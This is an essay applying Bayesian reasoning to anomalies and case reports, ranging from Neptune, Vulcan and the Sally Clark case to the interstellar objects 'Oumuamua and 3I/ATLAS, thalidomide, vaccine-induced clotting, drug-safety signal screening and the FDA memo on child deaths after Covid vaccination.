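An anomaly sometimes leads to the right explanation. By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed from the path Newton's theory of gravity predicted, even after astronomers allowed for the pull of the other known planets. The observations might have been bad, the law of gravity might have been slightly wrong, or an unseen planet might have been pulling on Uranus. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed there was an unseen planet and calculated where it had to be. Johann Galle searched for it from Berlin on 23 September 1846, the day he received Le Verrier's letter, and found Neptune within one degree of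 the predicted place.

If Uranus had strayed for some other reason, and an undiscovered planet happened to exist anyway, that planet would have had a 2 in 360, or 1 in 180, chance of being within a degree of the place along the zodiac that Le Verrier predicted. So the discovery favoured his explanation over a lucky find by a factor of about 180, and over explanations without a planet by far more. He had some luck, since Neptune is about a sixth closer to the Sun than he had assumed. But astronomers soon estimated Neptune's mass from the orbit of its moon, and the planet was heavy enough to account for the irregularities in Uranus's orbit.

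In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar anomaly in Mercury's orbit. The oval orbit slowly turns around the Sun, and it was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. The modern figure for the excess is 43 arcseconds a century, or one degree in about 8,400 years. He again proposed unseen matter, either a planet or a group of small bodies closer to the Sun than Mercury.

Case reports soon arrived. A village doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote that he had seen a black spot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier interviewed him and believed him, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. Astronomers watched for it to cross the Sun again, including on a date in March 1877 that Le Verrier had chosen, and saw nothing. Two experienced American observers reported seeing it during an eclipse in 1878, but most of their colleagues thought they had seen stars. Eclipse photographs taken up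 to 1908 showed no planet. In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, accounted for the extra 43 arcseconds without a planet.

In 1859 nobody could have known that the two cases would end differently. Someone going by precedent would have favored Vulcan, since an unseen planet had explained the previous anomaly. The true explanation remained in the catch-all for 56 years.

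The two anomalies already differed in what astronomers could predict from them. Neptune had pulled Uranus forward until Uranus overtook it in the early 1820s, and had held Uranus back after that, so the errors in Uranus's predicted position showed where the unseen planet was. Mercury's orbit turned at a steady rate. A small planet close to Mercury or a bigger one nearer the Sun could cause that, wherever the planet was at the time. Le Verrier could therefore tell Galle where to look for Neptune, but he could only tell people to keep looking for Vulcan.

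Astronomers confirmed Neptune in one night, but the case for Vulcan weakened slowly. If each good eclipse search had an even chance of revealing Vulcan, five failures would divide the odds that it existed by 32. By about 1900 astronomers had good reason to doubt Vulcan but still had no good alternative explanation for Mercury's orbit.

Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, analyses both cases with Bayes factors and points out that general relativity had no adjustable parameters. Suppose that, depending on its mass and distance, Vulcan could have produced any excess from 0 to 100 arcseconds with equal probability, and that astronomers could measure the excess to the nearest arcsecond. The observed value then had a probability of about 1% under the Vulcan hypothesis and nearly 100% under general relativity, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 100 in favour of general relativity before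 counting the failed searches for Vulcan.

### Sally Clark

An anomaly can also mislead people who never work out how likely the alternative was. In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons, who had died suddenly about a year apart. The paediatrician Roy Meadow told the court that a family like hers had a 1 in 73 million chance of two cot deaths, which are sudden deaths of babies for which doctors can find no cause.

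A study had estimated the risk of one cot death at 1 in 8,543 for a baby in a non-smoking household with a wage earner and a mother over 26. The figure of 73 million comes from squaring 8,543, which is correct only if the two deaths are independent. But brothers share genes and a home, so the first death is a reason to think the second baby was also at higher risk. The second factor should have been the risk to a baby whose brother had already died. Arthur and colleagues apply the same rule to a lifeless planet that shows two apparent signs of life.

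The mathematician Ray Hill of Salford University estimated that a second cot death is five to ten times more likely after a first. That alone would change the figure to between 1 in 7 million and 1 in 15 million. The study's figure also took account of three features of the family that lower the risk, but not that both babies were boys, which raises it.

A worse error was to treat the figure as the probability that Clark was innocent. Two babies had died, and every explanation for that is rare, so the figure has to be compared with the probability of a mother murdering two babies. Hill estimated that single cot deaths outnumber single infant murders by about 17 to 1, and double cot deaths outnumber double murders by about 9 to 1. On the second estimate, before considering any medical evidence, the chance that the boys had died of cot death was about 90%.

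Squaring the 17 would have given odds of 289 to 1 in Clark's favour. Hill's figure is lower because a parent who has killed one child is much more likely than other parents to kill another. Assuming independence understates the probability of two murders as well as the probability of two cot deaths, and here it understates the probability of two murders more.

Even Hill's comparison included only two hypotheses. Infection was a third possibility, but the jury never heard the evidence for it. The Court of Appeal quashed Clark's conviction in 2003, after it emerged that the prosecution's pathologist had not disclosed tests that found bacteria in the younger boy's body.

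### 'Oumuamua

Astronomers disagree in a similar way about objects from other stars. In October 2017 a telescope in Hawaii found 'Oumuamua, the first one seen passing through the solar system. It was already on its way out, and astronomers could observe it for only about two months.

*The Loeb Scale* (Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb, 2025) describes what was odd about 'Oumuamua. Its brightness changed by a factor of ten as it turned every eight hours, which suggests a body at least ten times as long as it was wide, or else a flat disc. It also had a slight acceleration that gravity could not explain, of about 5 millionths of a metre per second squared. Comets accelerate this way when escaping gas pushes them, but telescopes found no gas or dust around 'Oumuamua. In 2018 the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb and his colleague Shmuel Bialy suggested that sunlight was pushing it. That would require an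 object less than a millimetre thick, and they raised the possibility that somebody had built it.

The missing gas counts against an ordinary comet. But as in the lighthouse table, the probability that explanation loses is divided among several others. Centauri Dreams' *3I/ATLAS* (2025) mentions two natural proposals, a fragment of a small icy world around another star and a "hydrogen iceberg". Gas from either could be hard to detect. Loeb objected that hydrogen ice would evaporate long before it got here. In 2023 two astronomers proposed that ordinary water ice could have trapped hydrogen during the journey and released it when the Sun warmed the ice. Astronomers have also identified more than a dozen small bodies in our solar system that accelerate without visible gas.

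None of these explanations is generally accepted, and nobody can test them on 'Oumuamua, which is now too far away for any telescope to observe. The bodies in our solar system matter most for the odds, because they show that at least one of 'Oumuamua's two strangest features occurs naturally.

### 3I/ATLAS

The second interstellar object, 2I/Borisov, was plainly a comet. The third, 3I/ATLAS, was discovered on 1 July 2025. Within a month, Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb (2025), in *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?*, had listed nine considerations in favour of an artificial origin, most of which look different now. They called the paper "largely a pedagogical exercise".

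| Claimed oddity | Chance if natural, as first stated | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| orbit within 5° of the Earth's orbital plane, travelling backwards | 0.2% | a forward orbit in that plane would have looked just as odd, which makes it 0.4% |
| close passes by Venus, Mars and Jupiter | 0.005% | these are the best three of eight planets |
| about 20 km across | about a millionth of the chance for 'Oumuamua | it is about 2.6 km across |
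| no gas | none given | it gave off carbon dioxide and later water |
| behind the Sun, as seen from Earth, at its closest to the Sun | 7% | one object in 14 would do this |
| came from a direction that made it hard to spot early | none given | the most sensitive surveys avoid that part of the sky |
| little thrust needed to reach Mars or Jupiter | none given | this follows from passing close to them |

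The size and the missing gas were the strongest points, and new data greatly weakened both. In *Nucleus and Postperihelion Activity of Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS*, Hui, Jewitt and colleagues (2026) used the Hubble Space Telescope to separate the solid core from the glow around it. They put the core's radius at 1.3 km, compared with the 10 km used in the original claim, so its volume is about 1/450 as large. The new radius is still about twice the 0.6 km limit that Eldadi and colleagues had set for a comet from a common population. Hui and colleagues infer that astronomers probably missed several similar objects before 2017, unless small interstellar objects greatly outnumber large ones.

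*Discovery and Preliminary Characterization of a Third Interstellar Object* (2025) attributes the late detection to the object's path across the crowded band of the Milky Way. More sensitive surveys usually avoid that region, so a less sensitive survey found the object first.

### Oddities chosen afterwards

To assess the close passes, Hibberd and colleagues kept the orbit fixed and calculated how often each planet would be so well placed if the object had arrived at a random time. They got 5.5% for Venus, 4.0% for Mars and 2.2% for Jupiter, and multiplied these to get 0.005%. The pass by Venus was close only in a relative sense, since the object stayed at least 97 million kilometres away.

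Nobody had named those three planets in advance. Applied to all eight planets, the same formula gives a chance of about 0.8% that at least three would be as well placed as Venus, which is about 160 times higher. That figure still covers only one kind of coincidence. An orbit at right angles to the planets' orbits, a close pass by the Earth or an arrival from the direction of a famous star would also have counted as an oddity.

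Loeb nevertheless combined the probabilities for the growing list, telling The Debrief that "if you combine all of them, the probability is extremely small". IBTimes UK's *Avi Loeb Calculates 3I/ATLAS is One in 100 Million Chance* multiplied 0.0005% for the size by 0.2% for the orbit and presented the result as the object's chance of being natural. This is the same error as in the Clark case. The figure is at best the chance that a natural object would have both features, and no one had worked out how probable they were for an artificial one. The figure also depended on a size estimate that turned out to be wrong.

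The length of the list isn't evidence either. Suppose an ordinary comet has 300 measurable features, such as its colour, its spin, the angles of its jets and the amounts of various metals in its gas. If each has a 5% chance of looking odd, a typical comet will have about 15 oddities. Multiplying those 15 chances together gives about 1 in 33 billion billion, so this method would make almost any comet look nearly impossible. Laplace's draw of 475,813 was improbable in the same way.

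IBTimes UK's *3I/ATLAS Shock* reported that Loeb's list had eight anomalies on 29 October 2025 and later 15. IBTimes UK's *What If 3I/ATLAS Is AI/ATLAS?* (2026) later put the number at 18. We should expect the list to grow when many telescopes watch a comet for months. The astronomer Jason Wright, Kipping's co-author, attributed the anomalies to statistical quirks and normal cometary behaviour, according to IBTimes UK (2025).

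Loeb compared 3I/ATLAS with the comets of our solar system and with Borisov. But comets that formed around other stars could differ from ours in many ways, and Borisov was the only earlier one anyone had studied. When a reference class is this small, its next member is likely to look unusual.

### What would have counted?

An oddity found afterwards can still be a good reason to make a prediction. Hibberd and colleagues made some, as Le Verrier had. They calculated that if the object were going to send a craft to the Earth, the best arrival dates would be between 21 November and 5 December 2025. They also calculated that steering gently towards Jupiter would need an acceleration of about 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ au per day squared (an au is the distance from the Earth to the Sun).

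No craft arrived, and Hui and colleagues' figures for the comet's orbit imply an acceleration of about 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ in the same units, roughly 1,200 times smaller than the steering hypothesis predicted. An estimate of the comet's size from that acceleration and the gas it was losing agrees with the Hubble measurement. So the ordinary explanation predicted the acceleration far better than the steering hypothesis did.

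Radio searches found nothing either. Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues (2025), in *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope*, searched 3I/ATLAS for radio signals on 18 December 2025, the day before it came closest to Earth. They could have detected a transmitter of about 100 milliwatts, weaker than many mobile phones. *Periodic Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026) notes that two other observatories had also reported no credible signal, and describes a search for transmitters that switch on and off. These results count only against a craft that would be transmitting on the frequencies searched. NASA (2026) now describes 3I/ATLAS as a comet with an ancient, distant origin.

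The hypothesis of a craft with unknown aims is much harder to test. Hibberd and colleagues treated the passes near Venus, Mars and Jupiter as evidence of interest in those planets. They also suggested that a craft would keep its distance from the Earth to avoid being noticed. If either a close approach or a wide one would have fitted the hypothesis, the distance from the Earth has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

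Kipping and Wright make this a general objection. Since we don't know what aliens can do or want, we can explain any observation by supposing suitable aliens, so a search for data "consistent with aliens" would always succeed. They describe the alien hypothesis as giving every observation a probability close to 1, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive observations can't add up to more than 1. If visitors might equally well do any one of a thousand different things, each has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The hypothesis is therefore weaker than Kipping and Wright suggest, since it may predict a particular anomaly no better than natural explanations do.

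A believer can avoid this by making a specific claim, for example that one visiting craft in ten would travel in the plane of the planets to see as many of them as possible. The orbit of 3I/ATLAS then has a likelihood ratio of 10% over 0.2%, or 50. Someone who gave an interstellar object one chance in a million of being a craft would raise that to about 1 in 20,000. But the believer should also accept the other predictions that follow, such as the craft slowing down or changing course near a planet.

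### The Loeb Scale

Eldadi and colleagues proposed the Loeb Scale to grade interstellar objects from 0 to 10. They modelled it on the Torino Scale, which astronomers use to rate the danger of asteroid impacts on Earth. Levels 0 to 3 are for natural objects, including some with unexplained features. Level 4 is for objects with features that might indicate technology. Levels 5 to 7 are for suspected technology, and levels 8 to 10 are for technology that direct investigation has confirmed. They rated Borisov 0 and both 'Oumuamua and 3I/ATLAS 4.

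Level 4 requires everything that level 3 does, including that "comprehensive analysis" has found no satisfactory natural explanation. Eldadi and colleagues gave 3I/ATLAS its grade in August 2025, less than two months after its discovery, based partly on its apparent lack of gas and estimated diameter of 20 km. Both turned out to be wrong, and Loeb himself has said that the object is most likely natural, according to IBTimes UK. The scale also doesn't account for how many features astronomers examined before they found the odd ones, so the most closely studied objects will tend to get the highest grades.

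### A reason to look and a reason to believe

Loeb's supporters and critics agree on more than the headlines suggest. *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (Szocik and Loeb, 2026) sets out the philosophical debate. Tim Lomas argued in 2024 that nobody should rule out extraterrestrial explanations in advance, since scientists already study other planets, signs of life and interstellar travel. W. C. Lane argued in 2025 that the taboo against such explanations is mostly social and has little to do with evidence. Both are right that a prior of zero would be a mistake, because no amount of evidence could then raise it (Cromwell's rule).

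In 2023, the philosopher Christopher Cowie replied to arguments of this kind about 'Oumuamua. He argued that an artificial explanation does not become probable just because no natural one satisfies everyone, since a weak natural explanation can still be better than a weaker artificial one, and there may be natural explanations that no one has thought of. Cowie later added that the huge number of planets does not show that life or technology is common.

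Philosophers call such missing explanations unconceived alternatives. In 2023 Peter Vickers and colleagues, including Cowie, argued that these alternatives limit how confident anyone can be of having detected life. They thought scientists had explored only a small part of the range of possible causes for most proposed signs of life. Scientists should therefore ask how thorough the search for other causes has been before they put a probability on life. The incomplete search makes it hard to defend any particular value of u in Kipping and Wright's threshold. Kipping had the same difficulty with the false-positive rate in his survey of planets.

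Unconceived alternatives are a strong objection when the only argument for an explanation is that the others have failed, but a weak one when the explanation has made a successful prediction that nothing else made. A believer could object that anyone can invoke them against any discovery, including Neptune. But the catch-all hypothesis, that the cause is something nobody has thought of, did not predict a planet within one degree of a particular spot, so it lost almost all its probability when Galle found one there.

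Szocik and Loeb accept Cowie's point and defend a more modest position, which separates reasons to investigate from reasons to believe. On their reading, level 4 means that astronomers should observe an object more closely while they can, and it does not measure the chance that somebody built it. They add that the new observations must be able to distinguish between competing explanations and be worth their cost, and that the special priority should end once natural explanations are adequate. By that last condition, 3I/ATLAS should probably have lost its level 4 rating.

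A claim can be worth checking even when nobody should believe it. If checking the lighthouse lamp costs £50 and a lamp that lights without power would be worth £50 million, a probability of one in a million is enough to justify the check. This argument is easy to abuse, because someone can always imagine a bigger prize. A check that could not change anyone's mind is worth nothing however big the prize is, and the £50 might do more good elsewhere.

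Closer observation can also be useful when the extraordinary explanation is false. Follow-up work showed that Borisov was unusually rich in carbon monoxide, and work on 3I/ATLAS found isotopes (forms of an element that differ in mass) that suggest it formed somewhere very cold.

Astronomers may soon have seen enough interstellar objects to estimate base rates. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile could find a new one every few months. After a few dozen, astronomers will be able to count how many travel close to the plane of the planets and how many accelerate without visible gas. Before they know what the next object looks like, Loeb and his critics could write down which features they would expect to see in a craft but rarely in a comet.

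## When have case reports been enough?

In the eighteenth century, many educated people thought that stones could not fall from the sky. Jaynes points out in *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers* that the idea seemed preposterous to anyone who knew the laws of mechanics, but not to people who didn't. Scientists settled the dispute largely on the evidence of stones that fell in Normandy one afternoon.

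### Stones from the sky

Witnesses alone had not changed many minds. In 1751 many people near Hrašćina, in Croatia, saw a fireball that dropped lumps of iron. In 1772 the chemist Antoine Lavoisier and two colleagues examined a stone that French farm workers had seen fall, and concluded that it was an ordinary rock struck by lightning. After a shower of stones in Gascony in 1790, about 300 people signed statements about it, and the editor of a scientific journal pitied a town whose officials would certify a folk tale. The same mistake could explain all of these reports, since country people everywhere might see lightning strike a field and then find an odd dark stone there.

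The prior probability that stones fall from the sky was already rising by 1803. The physicist Ernst Chladni had argued in a 1794 book that such stones came from beyond the Earth. In 1802 the English chemist Edward Howard analysed stones from reported falls in several countries and found nickel in the metal grains of each, which ordinary rocks struck by lightning would not all contain.

On 26 April 1803, more than 3,000 stones fell around the town of L'Aigle. The French Academy of Sciences sent the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to investigate. He interviewed people from many villages and found that local mineral collections had contained no such stones before that day. The stones lay in an ellipse about ten kilometres long, with the biggest at one end. Lightning would not have sorted them by size, and a hoaxer would have needed a large supply of rocks containing nickel and an understanding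 of how falling stones scatter. Biot's report convinced most of the remaining doubters that stones could fall from the sky.

The evidence from L'Aigle showed that stones fell from the sky, but not where they came from. Laplace had suggested in 1802 that volcanoes on the Moon threw them to Earth, and some scientists took that idea seriously for years after L'Aigle.

### Thalidomide

In medicine, a few reports have sometimes exposed an unexpected danger. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. Some babies were then born with phocomelia, in which the long bones of a limb are short or missing and the hand or foot grows close to the trunk. Phocomelia normally affects fewer than one baby in 100,000. The university children's clinic in Hamburg saw one case in 1959, 30 in 1960 and 154 in 1961.

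In November 1961 the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz told thalidomide's manufacturer that he suspected the drug of causing birth defects, and the company withdrew it in West Germany within two weeks. The following month the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that about 1.5% of babies had congenital abnormalities, but that almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide had severe ones.

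The weak point in Lenz's evidence was his patients' memories. Only about a fifth of the mothers mentioned the drug at first. Half did when he asked about it directly, but asking could have prompted false memories as well as true ones. The timing was harder to explain by false memories. Women who had taken thalidomide about five weeks after their last period tended to have babies with damaged ears. Those who took it a few days later tended to have babies with damaged arms, and later still, damaged legs. A mother who misremembered would not have known which date went with which injury. New cases also mostly stopped about nine months after the drug went off sale.

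Nobody knew how thalidomide did the damage. Japanese researchers identified the protein it binds to, cereblon, only in 2010.

McBride later accused another pregnancy drug, Debendox, of causing birth defects. More than 30 million women had taken it for morning sickness. About 3% of all babies have a birth defect, so roughly a million affected children would have been born to women who took Debendox by coincidence alone. The defects had no distinctive pattern, and large studies found no increase in risk. The manufacturer stopped selling the drug in 1983 because of lawsuits, and birth defects did not become rarer. Ten years later a tribunal struck McBride off the medical register for falsifying an animal experiment on another drug he suspected.

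### Five patients in Norway

In February 2021 Norway began giving AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine, mainly to health workers under 65. The authorities halted it on 11 March, after 132,488 first doses. Nina Schultz and colleagues then described five patients in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, all health workers aged 32 to 54 and four of them women. They had fallen ill seven to ten days after the first dose. They had blood clots, mostly in the veins that drain the brain, and a severe shortage of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. That combination is odd, because people short of platelets usually bleed. *Vaccine Induced Immune Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia*, a later paper from the same group, adds a sixth patient, for a total of five with clots in the brain's veins and one with a clot in the abdomen.

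To judge whether five brain clots is a lot, we need the number that would have happened anyway. About 13 adults in a million have such a clot each year. Women of working age have a higher rate, so 20 in a million is a fair guess for Norwegian health workers. Among 132,488 people over two weeks, that gives

132,488 × 20/1,000,000 × 14/365 ≈ 0.1

When the expected number is 0.1, five or more cases turn up by chance about once in 13 million times. If a vaccine that caused the condition would have an even chance of producing at least five cases, the likelihood ratio would be about 6.5 million, which would raise even the lighthouse odds of 1 to 1,000,000 to more than 6 to 1. But if the expected number were really 1, five or more cases would turn up by chance about once in 270 times.

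Anton Pottegård and colleagues used medical registers in Denmark and Norway to check the background rate. They found seven clots in the brain's veins within 28 days of vaccination among 281,264 people, when about 0.35 were expected.

Counting clots of every kind would have hidden the evidence. On the day Norway stopped the vaccine, the European Medicines Agency said it had 30 reports of clots among almost five million vaccinated Europeans, no more than usual for that many people. Clots in the legs and lungs are common, so a few cases of a very rare kind barely change the total.

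The Norwegian doctors also had a possible mechanism to test. Some patients who receive heparin, a drug that prevents clots, develop antibodies against platelet factor 4, a protein that platelets release. The antibodies activate the platelets, which form clots and get used up, so the patient has both clots and too few platelets. None of the five Norwegians had received heparin, but all five had high levels of such antibodies. Researchers in Germany and Austria independently found the same thing in a series of 11 vaccinated patients. *Systematic Review on Pathophysiological Complications in Severe COVID-19* describes that series, in which nine patients had clots in the brain's veins and six died. The doctors also found that blood from patients with the antibodies activated platelets.

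A positive antibody test alone would have been weak evidence. *High Prevalence of Anti-PF4 Antibodies Following ChAdOx1 nCov-19 (AZD1222) Vaccination* reports such antibodies in 29 of 43 vaccinated people who had no clots. If every patient and two thirds of healthy recipients test positive, the test has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. But the healthy people had low levels of antibodies that did not activate platelets, whereas the patients had high levels of antibodies that did. Clots in the brain don't ordinarily produce these antibodies either. When researchers tested stored blood from 93 patients who had such clots before the pandemic, none had the antibodies.

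In April 2021 the European regulator listed the disorder as a very rare side effect, and Norway dropped the vaccine the following month. The Norwegian rate was about one case in 25,000 vaccinated people, too low for the original trials to detect reliably.

### Why a few reports were enough

Several features can make a report very unlikely if the claim is false.

| Feature | What it counts against | Example |
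|---|---|---|
| a low and known background rate | coincidence | 0.1 expected brain clots in Norway |
| a distinctive pattern | confusion with common events | clots with too few platelets; stones with nickel |
| consistent timing | unrelated causes | ears, then arms, then legs |
| recurrence on re-exposure | something peculiar to the patient or the day | liver damage from halothane |
| a mechanism that someone can test | a catch-all of unknown causes | antibodies that activate platelets |

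Halothane was a common anaesthetic that doctors suspected of occasionally causing hepatitis. In 1969 Gerald Klatskin and Daniel Kimberg described an anaesthetist who had repeated attacks of hepatitis when he went back to working with it. They gave him a small dose to inhale, and the hepatitis returned within hours.

Re-exposure can provide strong evidence because each attempt that brings on an attack multiplies the odds that the drug is the cause. Suppose that a patient with a recurring illness has a 2% chance of an attack in any given week, and that the suspected drug, if it is the cause, always triggers one within a week. Three re-exposures, each followed by an attack within a week, have a likelihood ratio of 50 × 50 × 50, or 125,000, which would raise the odds from 1:1,000,000 to 1:8. This multiplication is valid only if the patient does not know when the dose is real, since someone who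 expects a headache is more likely to have one. Nobody can ethically repeat an exposure that may kill, or repeat a pregnancy to test thalidomide.

Jeffrey Aronson and Manfred Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes That Provide Definitive Evidence*, went further and argued that a single case can sometimes prove that a drug caused harm. They listed four kinds:

- doctors find the drug itself in the damaged tissue, as when a kidney stone turns out to be made of it
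- the injury has a location or pattern that only the drug could produce
- a physical or chemical test demonstrates the damage directly
- a patient catches an infection from a live vaccine or a contaminated product.

Such cases don't need statistics, because the background rate of kidney stones made of a drug is zero among people who have not taken it.

Paul Glasziou and colleagues (2007) asked the same question about benefits in *When Are Randomised Trials Unnecessary?* They compared a treatment's effect (the signal) with the ordinary course of the illness (the noise). A child with a bead stuck up one nostril will usually still have it an hour later, so if a parent closes the other nostril, blows into the child's mouth and the bead shoots out, nobody needs a control group. A cold gets better anyway, so recovering after eating garlic is almost no evidence that garlic works. Glasziou and colleagues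 suggested that bias is unlikely to explain an effect when the outcome becomes more than ten times as frequent. McBride's figures, 20% against 1.5%, gave a ratio of about 13.

Neither paper implies that striking stories are reliable. Unlike most UFO sightings, the fall at L'Aigle left stones that anyone who doubted the witnesses could examine.

### How regulators screen reports

Regulators cannot read every report with the care that the Norwegian doctors gave to five patients. The World Health Organization's global database holds tens of millions of reports of suspected side effects. To decide which combinations of drug and reaction to examine first, analysts compare the number of reports with an expected number, which they calculate from the database itself:

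expected = (reports of the drug × reports of the reaction)/all reports

Suppose that a database holds a million reports, of which 2,000 name a certain drug and 50 describe a rare kind of clot. If the two had nothing to do with each other, 2,000 × 50/1,000,000, or 0.1 reports, would mention both. Analysts then calculate a score called the information component, where O is the observed number and E the expected one:

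log2((O + 0.5)/(E + 0.5))

A score of 0 means there are as many reports as expected, and each extra point means about twice as many. The two added halves shrink the score towards 0 when the numbers are small, so that a single report cannot cause an alarm.

| Observed | Expected | Score without the added halves | Score with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
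| 100 | 2 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| 500 | 490 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Five reports score 3.2 when 0.1 are expected, while 500 score almost 0 when 490 are expected. Analysts usually flag a combination only if the lower end of the 95% range for its score is above 0. The five reports meet this threshold, with a lower end of about 1.6. Although the single report is a thousand times the expected number, its lower end is about −2, so it doesn't qualify.

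A high score only starts an investigation, because it can have causes other than the drug. The calculation counts reports, not patients, so a television programme about a drug and strokes can raise the score without any extra strokes. Insulin will have many reports of high blood sugar because the people who take it have diabetes. Duplicate reports of the same patient can also raise the score substantially when the expected number is 0.1. A database with 2,000 drugs and 2,000 reactions contains four million combinations, so if one in 1,000 crossed the threshold by chance, analysts would have 4,000 false alarms. They therefore read the individual reports for features like those of the Norwegian cases, and then compare rates of the reaction among people who did and did not take the drug.

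A low ratio of observed to expected reports does not show that a drug is safe. If one product accounts for half the reports in a database, its expected number of reports for any reaction is half the total for that reaction, so the observed number can never be more than twice the expected one, however dangerous the product is. Statisticians call this masking, and it became a real concern with Covid vaccines because they generated so many reports.

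Senator Ron Johnson, a Republican who chairs the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, has accused officials of ignoring the problem. According to Johnson (2026), Ana Szarfman, a data-mining expert at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), warned her seniors about masking in March 2021 and offered a newer algorithm that revealed hidden signals, but they told her to stop. If his account is right, they turned down a useful check, though each signal would still have needed an investigation. Johnson also argues, in a passage quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's own report shows no child deaths definitively caused by COVID vaccination*, that the raw number of reports should have been enough to raise the alarm. This argument is weaker, because a raw number has no expected number to compare it with.

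### The FDA memo on child deaths

The hardest cases have some of the features in the table and lack others. On 28 November 2025 Vinay Prasad, then the FDA's head of vaccines, emailed his staff that Covid vaccines had killed at least 10 American children. *Deaths in children due to COVID-19 vaccines and CBER's path forward* (Prasad, 2025) bases this figure on a staff review of 96 deaths reported between 2021 and 2024 to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which accepts reports from anyone. Prasad conceded that reviewers judge causes on a subjective scale. But he thought that his staff had been cautious in attributing deaths to the vaccines, and that the true number was higher because most people who start the reporting form give up.

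Twelve former FDA commissioners called the memo a threat to evidence-based vaccine policy, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that agency staff had already reviewed the reported deaths and reached different conclusions. KFF's *FDA Memo Linking COVID Vaccines to Child Deaths May Boost Uncertainty* (2025) noted that the memo gave no further evidence and that VAERS is meant to suggest hypotheses, not establish causes. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, defended going public before the work was complete, telling Mitchell (2025) in *FDA Chief Says He Has ‘Moral Duty’ to Expose COVID-19 Vaccine Deaths* that the agency had to share what it knew.

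The total number of reports could not have settled the matter. American children aged 5 to 17 die at a rate of very roughly 20 per 100,000 a year, mostly from accidents, violence and cancer. If 20 million of them each had two doses, about 300 would die by coincidence within two weeks of a dose. SAN's *The FDA said 10 kids died from COVID vaccines* found 34 such deaths in the database. So most coincidental deaths were never reported, and a total of 96 reports over four years is neither alarming nor reassuring.

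The better evidence is that the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, which use messenger RNA (mRNA), sometimes cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Prasad put the rate at 200 to 330 cases per million doses in young men and teenage boys, the group at highest risk. Myocarditis from other causes sometimes kills. The claim that these vaccines have killed a few children is therefore not extraordinary, and ordinary evidence could make it probable.

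Some of that evidence came from autopsies. In *Yes, Some Children May Have Died From COVID Shots*, the physician Benjamin Mazer cites two teenage boys who died of heart damage after their second dose. Connecticut's chief medical examiner published their cases in 2022. Officials from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) objected that tests had found a virus in one boy and a bacterium in the other. Mazer, who trained under the examiner, replies that the virus test cannot establish a real infection and that the bacterium usually grows after death. He also points to South Korea, where a panel of specialists attributed 21 adult deaths to vaccine myocarditis during a campaign that reached 44 million people. The vaccine expert Paul Offit told Mazer that he did not find the published cases definitive.

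### What the staff review found

The public saw the staff review only in May 2026, when Johnson attached it to a letter. It carries the date 5 December 2025, a week after Prasad's email. CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal*, an opinion article by the physician Jake Scott, gives the ratings of the 96 deaths:

| Link to the vaccine | Deaths |
|---|---|
| certain | 0 |
| probable | 2 |
| possible | 5 |
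| unlikely | 62 |
| impossible to assess | 27 |

"Probable" meant another cause was unlikely but could not be ruled out, and "possible" meant another cause could also explain the death. Most of the seven involved myocarditis. Scott accepts that fatal myocarditis after these vaccines is "rare but real" and agrees with the reviewers' recommendation to add fatal cases to the label's warning. He objects that Prasad turned cautious ratings into a finding that the vaccines had killed ten children.

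News reports mostly summarised the review by saying that it had not definitively linked any child's death to the vaccines, which is accurate but easy to misread as meaning that they caused no deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the two "probable" deaths has a 70% chance of being due to the vaccine and each of the five "possible" ones a 30% chance. The expected number of vaccine deaths is then 2 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.3, or about 3. If the seven judgements are independent, the chance that the vaccine caused none of the deaths is 0.3² × 0.7⁵, or about 1.5%, and the chance that it caused all seven is about 1 in 840.

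Scott also cites studies in which nobody died, including one of 333 young Americans with vaccine myocarditis. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.9% on the death rate, so if 1,000 American children had the condition, up to nine deaths would be compatible with the study. It shows that deaths are rare, but doesn't establish whether there were none or seven.

Prasad blames interference for the difference between his count of ten deaths and the review's seven. "They changed the report", he said in Reason's *Vinay Prasad* (2026), adding that the change followed the publicity about his email and that the motives were political or professional. The records Johnson released confirm that officials first rated ten deaths as probably or possibly due to the vaccine, then moved three of them to "unlikely" or "un-assessable", but they don't show why. Reviewers often change ratings as more medical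 records arrive, and they also sometimes give in to pressure, so the change alone is consistent with either explanation.

The memo's broadest suggestion was that vaccination might have harmed more children than it saved. Case reports cannot test this, because the answer depends on how many children would have died without the vaccine. Prasad admitted that nobody knows whether vaccination harmed more than it saved. In August 2026, *Unvaccinated COVID-19 Infection Tied to Higher Myocarditis Risk* (McCrear, 2026) described a study of four million people, in which unvaccinated children and young adults who caught Covid had higher risks of myocarditis and death than vaccinated ones who did not. Prasad had already objected to such comparisons because vaccinated people still catch Covid. He wants to compare the vaccine plus the virus with the virus alone. He also argues that studies miss mild infections,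 which makes the virus look more dangerous than it is. Both objections are reasonable, and a study could meet them by following vaccinated and unvaccinated children from the same date, whether or not they later became infected.

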